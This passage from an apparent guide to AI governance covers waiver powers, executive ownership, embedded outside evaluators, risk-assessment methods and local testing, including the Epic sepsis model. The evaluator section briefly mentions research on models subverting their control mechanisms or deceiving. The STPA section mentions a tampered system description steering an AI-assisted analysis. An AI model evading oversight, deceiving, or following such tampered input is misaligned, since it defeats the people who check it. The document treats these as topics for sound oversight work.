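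The US Department of Homeland Security has given one official too broad a power to waive its AI rules. Its revised AI directive took effect in September 2026, and the department released it in October with little publicity. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its outright prohibitions. One of these bars the department from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of people.

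Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that the officer can lift the ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and without an expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that meets this condition.

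Both critics work for civil liberties campaign groups, but their objection is sound whatever one thinks of the department's surveillance. A prohibition exists for cases in which officials have a strong reason to go ahead, so an official who wants to go ahead should not be able to lift it alone. The waiver power in the White House memorandum on high-impact AI is narrower, because officials can waive its minimum practices only on stated grounds.

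An organisation can keep waivers useful by limiting each one to a single control on a single system, requiring a signature from someone outside the team that benefits, and setting a date when the control resumes unless someone renews the waiver. Some rules should allow no waivers. If the supplier has banned using customers' health data for marketing, for instance, an executive who wants to lift the ban should have to persuade the board to change the policy.

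### Who holds the job now

Companies disagree about which executive should be in charge of AI governance. In 2026, IANS, which sells security research, and the executive search firm Artico Search surveyed 514 chief information security officers, who lead their companies' security work, on this question. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports the results.

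| Company revenue | Security chiefs surveyed | Security chief is accountable | Chief information officer is accountable | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | Security chief |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Chief information officer |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

Between 15% and 19% of the security chiefs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Some of these companies may have nobody in charge, while others may share the job among several executives or give it to a committee. A security chief might also not know about an arrangement in the legal or product department.

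The lead of chief AI officers at the largest companies, 22% to 18%, amounts to only about three companies among 73 respondents. IANS and Artico also have a commercial interest in new executive roles, although that is no reason to doubt the answers.

Boards are further behind. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of smaller ones had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. More of the largest companies, 65%, had a head of AI security, though most of these people also held another leadership job. Security staff may be well placed to stop an agent that leaks passwords, but they are less likely to notice that an assistant gives worse answers to customers who write poor English.

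The published figures concern accountability, but an executive can be accountable for AI governance without having the power to switch a system off. An organisation can quickly check whether its staff know who has that power by asking three people separately who could stop a particular high-risk system tonight. If their answers differ, naming an accountable executive has not made this clear.

### Why the roles fail

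People who do this work have described its problems in detail. Deng and colleagues found 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI" in industry, the usual name there for safety and ethics work. The studies run from 2019 to August 2025, and all of them gathered evidence from practitioners. Of these, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops.

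The roles have become more formal. In the earlier studies, enthusiasts often did the work on their own initiative, and companies reacted to public criticism more than they looked for problems. From about 2023, researchers more often found dedicated posts, written policies, steering committees and regular testing. Some practitioners' performance targets included documentation.

Yet more than 120 of the papers report that companies give the work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Specialists often have to fit a fairness or privacy assessment into a product team's timetable and budget, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Companies have too few specialists in design, user research and policy, and those they do have often have little job security. Staff take on extra duties to keep the work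 going, and many burn out. Startups have even less room for the work than large technology companies.

Most of the evidence in those 120 papers comes from people who do or care about this work, so the papers are not independent measurements of how companies behave. Staff in almost any department would say that theirs deserves more money. The studies also draw heavily on the United States, and few are specifically about generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Still, ordinary grumbling about budgets is unlikely to explain all of this evidence, because the same complaint recurs over six years and across many kinds of company, and the accounts are specific about how the problem happens.

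The larger gap in this research is evidence about what works, since only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. The research gives good reason to believe that a specialist without authority will lose arguments about launch dates, but it doesn't show whether a committee prevents more harm than a named owner does. An organisation choosing between them has to rely on general reasoning about incentives and on its own records.

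*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express ethical concerns in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. They therefore took on considerable personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. The study predates many of the formal posts that Deng and colleagues describe. Holding such a post probably gives a specialist some protection, but not if the manager of a product they delay also decides their pay.

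That suggests a simple safeguard: having somebody outside the product team handle the appraisal and pay of anyone with the power to stop its system. Practitioners in the studies also found that they got more attention from leaders when they could point to a legal requirement or a customer's demand. Deployers can help by making such demands. If the energy supplier asks its software firm who can withdraw a faulty update, and makes a satisfactory answer a condition of renewing the contract, the firm's safety staff will have an argument that their managers understand.

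### Outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company it examines for promotion, but it normally can't stop a system. It can report to the board, a regulator or the public, but the company, which bears the cost of any delay, can ignore the report or end the arrangement. How much an assessor can achieve therefore depends mainly on what it is allowed to see and publish.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. They work in the company's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants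 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company's reason for the arrangement is that it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions based on information it can't release. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The update also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

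Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the arrangement began. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't send its regulator away after a bad report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and harm only its own reputation. That harm might be serious, since Anthropic has advertised the arrangement, but the risk of it gives METR influence rather than the power to stop a model.

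OpenAI followed in November by giving a narrower task to each of four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
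- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
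- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements, though it will also publish some findings.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit what an assessor publishes without having a veto (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

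The right to describe these limits lets readers distinguish a clean result from an incomplete investigation, and it has already mattered. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and the restrictions may prevent a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but argues that the access falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That criticism seems fair, because employee-level access would let assessors follow a problem into a part of the company that nobody had thought to include in the contract.

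There is a good case for giving assessors deep access, although the assessors who make that case would also benefit from that access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model come too late for harm that arises while the developer is using the model internally. They also reveal little about the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

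The energy supplier will learn something from these reports about the model behind its assistant, but nothing about its own tariff documents or refund rules. It would have to hire an assessor itself to examine those. Deng and colleagues warn that such work is not truly independent when the company pays for it, chooses the subject and controls the terms. The supplier can reduce the problem by agreeing the scope and publication rights before the assessor starts, paying the full fee whatever the result, and having the board and the system's owner receive the report at the same time.

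## Assessing the risks of a system already in use

A risk assessment covers how a system could harm people, how likely and how bad each harm would be, and whether the controls are good enough. The energy supplier should begin with the tool that cleans up its register of homes with medical equipment, since wrongly removing a home could leave someone's ventilator without power.

### From description to acceptance

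The assessor starts by describing how people actually use the tool. According to its inventory entry, a clerk approves every suggested removal. If the log shows that the clerk spends only about eight seconds on each of a month's 400 suggestions, that is too little time to check anything that isn't on the screen, and the assessor should note this in the description.

The next task is to list the people affected. Besides the account holders, they include a lodger who uses the equipment but isn't named on the bill, the relatives who would have to cope with a power cut, and the engineers who trust the register.

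The next step is to look for hazards. Suppose the tool treats a change of account holder as a sign that the person with the equipment has moved out. If a couple switches the bill from one name to the other, they may drop off the register even though one of them still relies on a ventilator at home.

To estimate the likelihood, the supplier phones 200 of the homes it has removed and finds that two still have the equipment. At that rate, 400 removals a month include four mistakes. Nobody puts those homes back, so 48 are missing after a year. If planned work cuts power to 2% of homes each month, about one of the 48 loses power without warning each month. An assessor who looked only at the monthly error rate would miss this accumulation. Severity is harder to estimate because it depends on how long each ventilator's battery lasts and who is at home.

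The assessment covers existing controls and the evidence of whether they work. If the clerk who reviews the system's suggestions rejected three last year and approved about 48 wrong ones, the approval step catches very few errors.

The assessor can now judge the residual risk. Suppose the supplier phones every home before removing it from the register, and the calls prevent nine in ten mistakes. About five homes a year would still be wrongly removed, which is hard to justify when the benefit is a tidier list. The supplier would do better to keep each home on the register until somebody there confirms that the equipment has gone.

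Finally, a named person whose budget doesn't benefit from the tool should accept the remaining risk in writing, until a fixed date. If "the project team" accepts it, no one person has to defend the decision later.

### Evidence from a running system

A running system offers evidence that a planned one lacks: logs, complaints, overrides and appeals. Each of them can mislead.

Logs record what the system did but usually not what happened next, so the supplier has to match conversations with its refund records to find out who lost money. Complaints are useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor guide to how common those hazards are.

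Staff override the system when they reject its output. If the override rate falls from 8% to 1%, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its output. The time they spend on each case helps to distinguish these explanations.

Appeal results can be a poor guide to how often a system makes mistakes. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications for a discount, 200 people appeal and 90 of them win. The 45% success rate is weak evidence about the other 9,800 refusals, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others may not know that they can. The supplier knows only that at least 90 refusals were wrong. It would learn much more by having staff reassess a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

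### Failure mode and effects analysis

Structured methods make the search for hazards less dependent on what the team happens to think of. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, the team goes through a process one step at a time, asking how each step could fail and what would follow. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The method suits work with a fixed sequence, such as processing an insurance claim from upload to data extraction to payment.

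*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) applied this type of analysis to the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI tool that marks out treatment areas on cancer patients' scans and plans their radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the tool, so the team asked four language models for failures the experts had missed. The models produced 190 suggestions, and 79 remained after the team removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant ones.

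In the highest-scoring new failure, a user skips the quality checks, assuming the software has already done them. It scored 8 for severity, 5 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 360. The next highest were staff silently leaving the responsibility to others (256) and nobody having the job of validating the marked areas (192). Only these three new failures passed 125, the high-risk threshold from an earlier study, and a team that had examined only the software would have missed them all.

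The language models' scores were much higher than the experts', averaging 110 against 36, mostly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Nair and colleagues conclude that experts should still set the priorities. That is sensible, but the study didn't compare either set of scores with actual accidents, so it can't show which was more accurate.

Multiplying the scores can also hide important differences. Staff misunderstanding their training material scored 72 (9 × 8 × 1), and so did importing an outdated treatment plan (6 × 2 × 6). The experts thought the misunderstanding was far more frequent and more severe, but easy to notice. Teams should therefore read the three scores separately, starting with severity.

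### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA can miss harm that occurs when every part works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks instead at how people, organisations and programs control one another. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes a similar view of AI safety, arguing that AI is one component of a system and that engineers have to make the whole system safe.

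*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes how to apply the method to AI. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It draws a diagram showing who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back. Then the team asks how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send emails. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, which clashes with a meeting. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment, even though every tool has worked correctly.

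The user could lose privacy, and the colleagues might not learn of the change in time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. Applying them to the agent's email might give the following results.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | A colleague turns up at noon |
| The agent takes it and creates a hazard | The email reveals the medical appointment |
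| The timing or order is wrong | The email arrives after noon |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps sending reminders after everyone has replied |

The team then looks for causes of the privacy breach. The agent has to read the details of both events to find the clash, so the text it uses to write the email includes the private title. Nothing marks that title as private. If the user approves only the new time, nobody reads the email before it goes out.

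Doshi and colleagues turn these findings into rules that a separate program would enforce. One rule stops private details from reaching the email tool. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change, because only blocking emails would leave a colleague waiting at noon. The rules eliminated the violations in a mathematical model of the agent, but the researchers had not yet built the enforcement program for real agents.

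Two of Rismani and colleagues' observations are especially relevant to systems already in use. One is that a system that officially only advises people can partly control their decisions, as when a hospital requires doctors to use a warning system for sepsis in premature babies. The other is that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace safeguards that were adequate at launch. The team should therefore base its diagram on current practice, not the original design.

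STPA suits agents and other systems in which several people and programs share control, but it takes time, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main obstacle to its use. AI tools could do some of the work, but the paper also identifies hazards in such tools, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A less demanding option is to begin with the worst loss and stop when the findings no longer justify the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerned service reliability, but it suggests that even a modest analysis can be worthwhile.

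### Impact assessments

An impact assessment starts with the people a system affects. It can cover unfair treatment, lost opportunities and effects on a whole community, all of which can occur even when the system has no fault. It is the best choice for systems that influence decisions about people, and a team can use FMEA or STPA within it to look for causes.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of the standard ISO/IEC 42005, offers guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It covers benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. An organisation can use a short version of the assessment to decide which systems need a full one. The draft advises considering a reassessment when a system's purpose, users, data, performance or legal setting changes, and completing it before the change takes effect. If staff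 have already found a new use for a system, the organisation should reassess it immediately.

The EU's AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some high-risk systems. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It excludes critical infrastructure, so the energy supplier would not need an assessment for a system that helps to keep the electricity network safe. Deployers must send the results to the regulator, and they can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one does not apply yet, so for now most organisations with running systems can choose whether to do an assessment.

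Free guidance and software are available. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public bodies through five phases. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the Catalan data protection authority has released software that rates four risk indicators for each right affected.

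In a press release on its study of high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights said many people in the field don't know how to assess these risks systematically (FRA (2025)). Providers tended to consider privacy and discrimination but overlook other rights. Some providers of tools for assessing children's reading, for instance, had not considered the right to education. Many also relied on human oversight, although the people doing it may trust the output too much or miss its mistakes.

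The study is based on only 38 interviews, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so it can't show how common these failings are. They are plausible, though, because an organisation that assesses itself has little reason to look for expensive problems.

### Calculating the expected loss

Suppose a retailer has a customer-service assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month. It gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of them, or 1,000. Of those wrong answers, 40 (4%) cost the customer money, an average of $150 each. Customers' expected loss is $6,000 a month.

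The retailer also thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance each month that the assistant will leak customer data, which would cost $5 million. That adds an expected loss of $10,000 a month, so the leak appears to be the bigger risk.

| Risk | Calculation | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200,000 × 0.5% × 4% × $150 | $6,000 |
| Data leak, as estimated | $5 million × 1/500 | $10,000 |
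| Data leak, if half as likely | $5 million × 1/1,000 | $5,000 |

If the retailer's estimate of the chance of a leak is twice the true figure, wrong answers are the bigger risk. The two risks are equal when the chance of a leak is about 1 in 833. The retailer can't tell from its own records whether its estimate is too high, because two years without a leak has a probability of 95% if the monthly chance is 1 in 500 and 98% if it is 1 in 1,000.

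A rough estimate is useful even when its numbers are this uncertain, because other people can see its assumptions and challenge them. A security engineer can ask where the 1 in 500 came from, or whether the $5 million assumes that every customer's record leaks. The engineer would have much less to check if the assessors had only called a leak "a high risk".

The uncertainty may not affect the decision. Suppose a control costs $1,000 a month and halves the chance of a leak. It prevents an expected loss of $5,000 a month on the higher estimate and $2,500 on the lower one, so it is worth buying in both cases. The retailer needs to compare the cost of each control with the loss it prevents, and a ranking of the risks doesn't include either figure.

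Expected loss also doesn't show how much damage a single large loss would do. A retailer with $2 million in the bank could absorb losses of $10,000 a month for years, but a $5 million bill would bankrupt it.

### Coloured risk matrices

Many organisations assess risk with a coloured matrix instead of a calculation. The matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, with red cells for the highest risks and green cells for the lowest. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

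The shape of the grid causes part of the problem. If one risk is half as likely as another but would do twice as much damage, the two have the same expected loss. Risks of equal size therefore lie along a curve, which the straight edges of the cells can't follow. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets Cox's consistency conditions. In that scheme, the cell where likelihood and severity are both high is red, cells where either is low are green, and the rest are yellow.

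Even that scheme can mislead the retailer. It rates both a severe but unlikely leak and frequent but mild wrong answers green. A billing fault with a 10% monthly chance and a cost of $20,000 might count as medium on both scales and be rated yellow, although its expected loss is only $2,000 a month. Matrices perform worst when common risks are mild and rare ones are severe. Cox found that in such cases they can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

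Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is practical for the few systems that matter most. If the retailer puts the monthly chance of a leak between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, the expected loss is between $2,500 and $25,000. Since $6,000 falls within that range, the team can see that it doesn't know which risk is bigger. A matrix is still useful for starting a discussion about minor risks, provided nobody uses its colours to allocate a budget.

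### Harms that a total conceals

An assessment should show losses separately by customer group and by who pays for them. Suppose customers who write in Spanish account for 5% of the conversations but ten of the 40 losses from wrong answers. One in 1,000 of their conversations ends in a loss, compared with about one in 6,300 for everyone else, and the $6,000 figure for wrong answers doesn't show that difference. The overall total also mixes the customers' money with the retailer's, since customers pay for the wrong answers and the retailer pays most of the cost of a leak.

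Checking for differences by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data. Orrick reports that the EU's 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias beyond providers of high-risk systems. Organisations must still show that the use is strictly necessary and apply safeguards such as access controls and timely deletion.

Some harms should not be added into a total. If a system refuses people credit because of their ethnicity, faster service for everybody else doesn't make up for it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that reflects this principle. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, so a grave effect on one right stays visible.

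Rights can conflict. For example, scanning the energy supplier's chats for signs of medical equipment could protect customers' safety but would intrude on their privacy. A rule against all trade-offs doesn't resolve that conflict. Assessors can instead set a few limits that no benefit can override, such as a ban on unlawful discrimination, and weigh the remaining options openly. People will disagree about where those limits belong, so the assessment should give the reasons for them.

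### Consulting the people affected

EU law does little to make deployers consult the people their systems affect. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, a law firm's guide, says consultation is recommended during a fundamental rights assessment. It adds that the European Parliament's 2023 version would have required more information, including the specific risks to marginalised people. dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form for data protection and rights assessments, devotes about one of its 64 pages to the opinion of the people whose data the system uses.

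Consultation can change the assessment. Suppose the energy supplier invites a dozen households on its medical register to discuss its plan to phone homes before removing them. Several say they never answer unknown numbers because of scams, so the calls would prevent far fewer mistakes than the supplier assumed. One family explains that its ventilator battery lasts four hours, which is enough for an outage they have prepared for but not one that starts while they are asleep. The supplier now has a better estimate of severity and a stronger reason to keep homes on the register until someone confirms a change.

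Nair and colleagues showed their ten highest-scoring failures to two groups of clinical users in South Africa. Both groups agreed that staff might become complacent if they believed the software had checked everything, though they described local checks that made this less likely. They considered several other failures unlikely in their own clinics. The users also raised a practical concern about accidentally exporting the wrong plan, although a similar failure, importing an outdated plan, had scored only 72. These groups could correct the experts' picture of daily work, but patients might have raised different concerns, such as whether anyone would tell them about a mistake.

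The supplier should hold the discussion before it chooses its controls, and pay people for their time. It should invite staff who work with the tool and some people who have complained or appealed, because volunteers are often the people who find the system easiest to use. Afterwards, it should tell everyone which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest. A dozen households can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else on the register, so the person who signs the assessment must still make the decision.

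## Testing a system where it is used

The likelihoods in a risk assessment are more reliable when they come from tests on the organisation's own cases. A supplier's test results reflect the people, records and working habits in the supplier's data, which may differ from the organisation's. Suppose the firm that built the energy supplier's assistant reports that it answers 98% of questions correctly. If most of the test questions were about meter readings, that figure is weak evidence of how well the assistant answers questions about refunds.

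### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

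Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63.

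The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, about 6,900, and only 843 of those involved sepsis. Staff therefore had to examine about eight patients to find one case, and doctors had usually noticed that case already. In just 7% of the sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient whom clinicians had missed, Healthcare IT News reported.

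Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its alerts came after a doctor had begun treatment. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found the model little better than random alerts in two county emergency departments.

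Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted as sepsis.

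| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were roughly right this time. But a hospital still can't copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. The study didn't measure whether the model saves lives.

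The 60% figure is too high for Michigan. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

The unit of measurement also affects the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers scored it once per patient, but 0.62 when they scored each prediction separately. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to a particular alert.

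Epic said in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Designing a local test

Suppose the energy supplier wants to know how well its assistant answers questions about refunds. It should first choose an outcome that matters to customers, such as whether someone who followed the answer would get the money they were owed. Satisfaction ratings won't show this, because a customer may be delighted with a wrong answer. Usage data can be just as unhelpful. US auditors found that the tax agency's chatbot data were too unreliable to show whether its chatbots worked, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

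The supplier then draws a random sample from recent conversations, including the misspelled and confusing ones. Rare but dangerous cases need a separate sample. If 100 of 20,000 conversations a month mention a smell of gas, a random sample of 300 will probably contain only one or two of them. The supplier should test all 100 and report the result separately, because a bad answer about gas would barely change an overall score based on hundreds of correct answers about bills.

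Two experienced staff members then write down the correct answer to each question from the current rules. They do this without seeing the assistant's reply, because people who see it first are more likely to accept it. A third person settles disagreements. If the first two disagree on 5% of the questions, the supplier can't rely on a measured error rate of 2%, and should probably clarify its refund rules first.

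Independent labels are harder to get once a system influences what people do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. Testing both versions without showing staff any alerts would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The energy supplier can get independent labels for its register tool more easily, by having the clerk investigate and decide on a random sample of homes before seeing the tool's suggestions.

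Before anyone sees the results, the supplier should set the pass mark and write down what will happen if the assistant fails. Otherwise a team that hoped for 1% wrong answers and got 3% will find reasons why 3% is acceptable.

### How many cases are enough

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So if the assistant makes no mistakes in 300 cases, the supplier can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. Since 2,000 customers a month ask about refunds, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean about 20 wrong answers a month.

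The supplier would need 3,000 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 100 messages about gas a month, collecting them would take two and a half years. Passing every such message to a person immediately would be better.

A pass mark of zero failures in 300 cases will also often fail a good system. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5%, well within a limit of 1%, it has only a 22% chance of passing. If the supplier instead tested 2,000 cases and allowed up to 12 failures, the same assistant would pass about four times in five, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass less than one time in twenty.

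These calculations assume that the cases are independent and typical of current use. A single outdated tariff document can make the assistant fail every question on one subject, and a sample from July may contain no questions about winter discounts.

### Comparing groups

An overall failure rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose an employer's screening tool selects 60 of 200 men for interview and 42 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination.

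A *z* score helps show whether chance could explain the gap. It is the difference between the two rates divided by the standard error, which is roughly the difference to expect by chance if the tool treated both groups alike. The tool selected 102 of the 400 applicants, or 25.5%, so the standard error is √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.0436. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by 0.0436 gives a *z* of about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a *z* more than 2 above or below zero less than one time in twenty.

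At a smaller employer, the tool selects 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The ratio is slightly worse, at 0.67, but *z* is only about 1.2. The sample is too small to show whether the tool is fair, so the employer should add more months of applications before drawing a conclusion. In a very large sample, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 29.4% give a *z* of about 2.9, although the ratio is 0.98.

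Unlike selection rates, error rates depend on who was suitable. A test of equal error rates compares how often the tool wrongly flags or misses people in each group. Calibration is a different standard, which requires a score or flag to mean the same thing for every group. Suppose the energy supplier uses a tool to predict which customers will miss payments, and asks flagged customers for a deposit.

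| | Tenants | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who will miss payments | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Customers flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged customers who will miss payments | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Late payers the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Reliable payers wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of late payers in each. Yet tenants who always pay on time are four times as likely to have to pay a deposit as homeowners who always pay on time. If the supplier flags fewer tenants to close that gap, the tool will miss more tenants who fall behind, or its flags will no longer be equally reliable for the two groups. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if both groups miss payments equally often or the tool predicts perfectly.

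The choice should depend on what happens to people after a flag. A deposit is a burden, so the supplier should give most weight to reliable payers wrongly flagged. If the supplier instead offered flagged customers a payment plan, missing someone who needed help would be the worse error. The supplier should also repeat the comparison in live use, because Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model showed a new bias in its pilot after the city had corrected an earlier one.

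### Language models and agents

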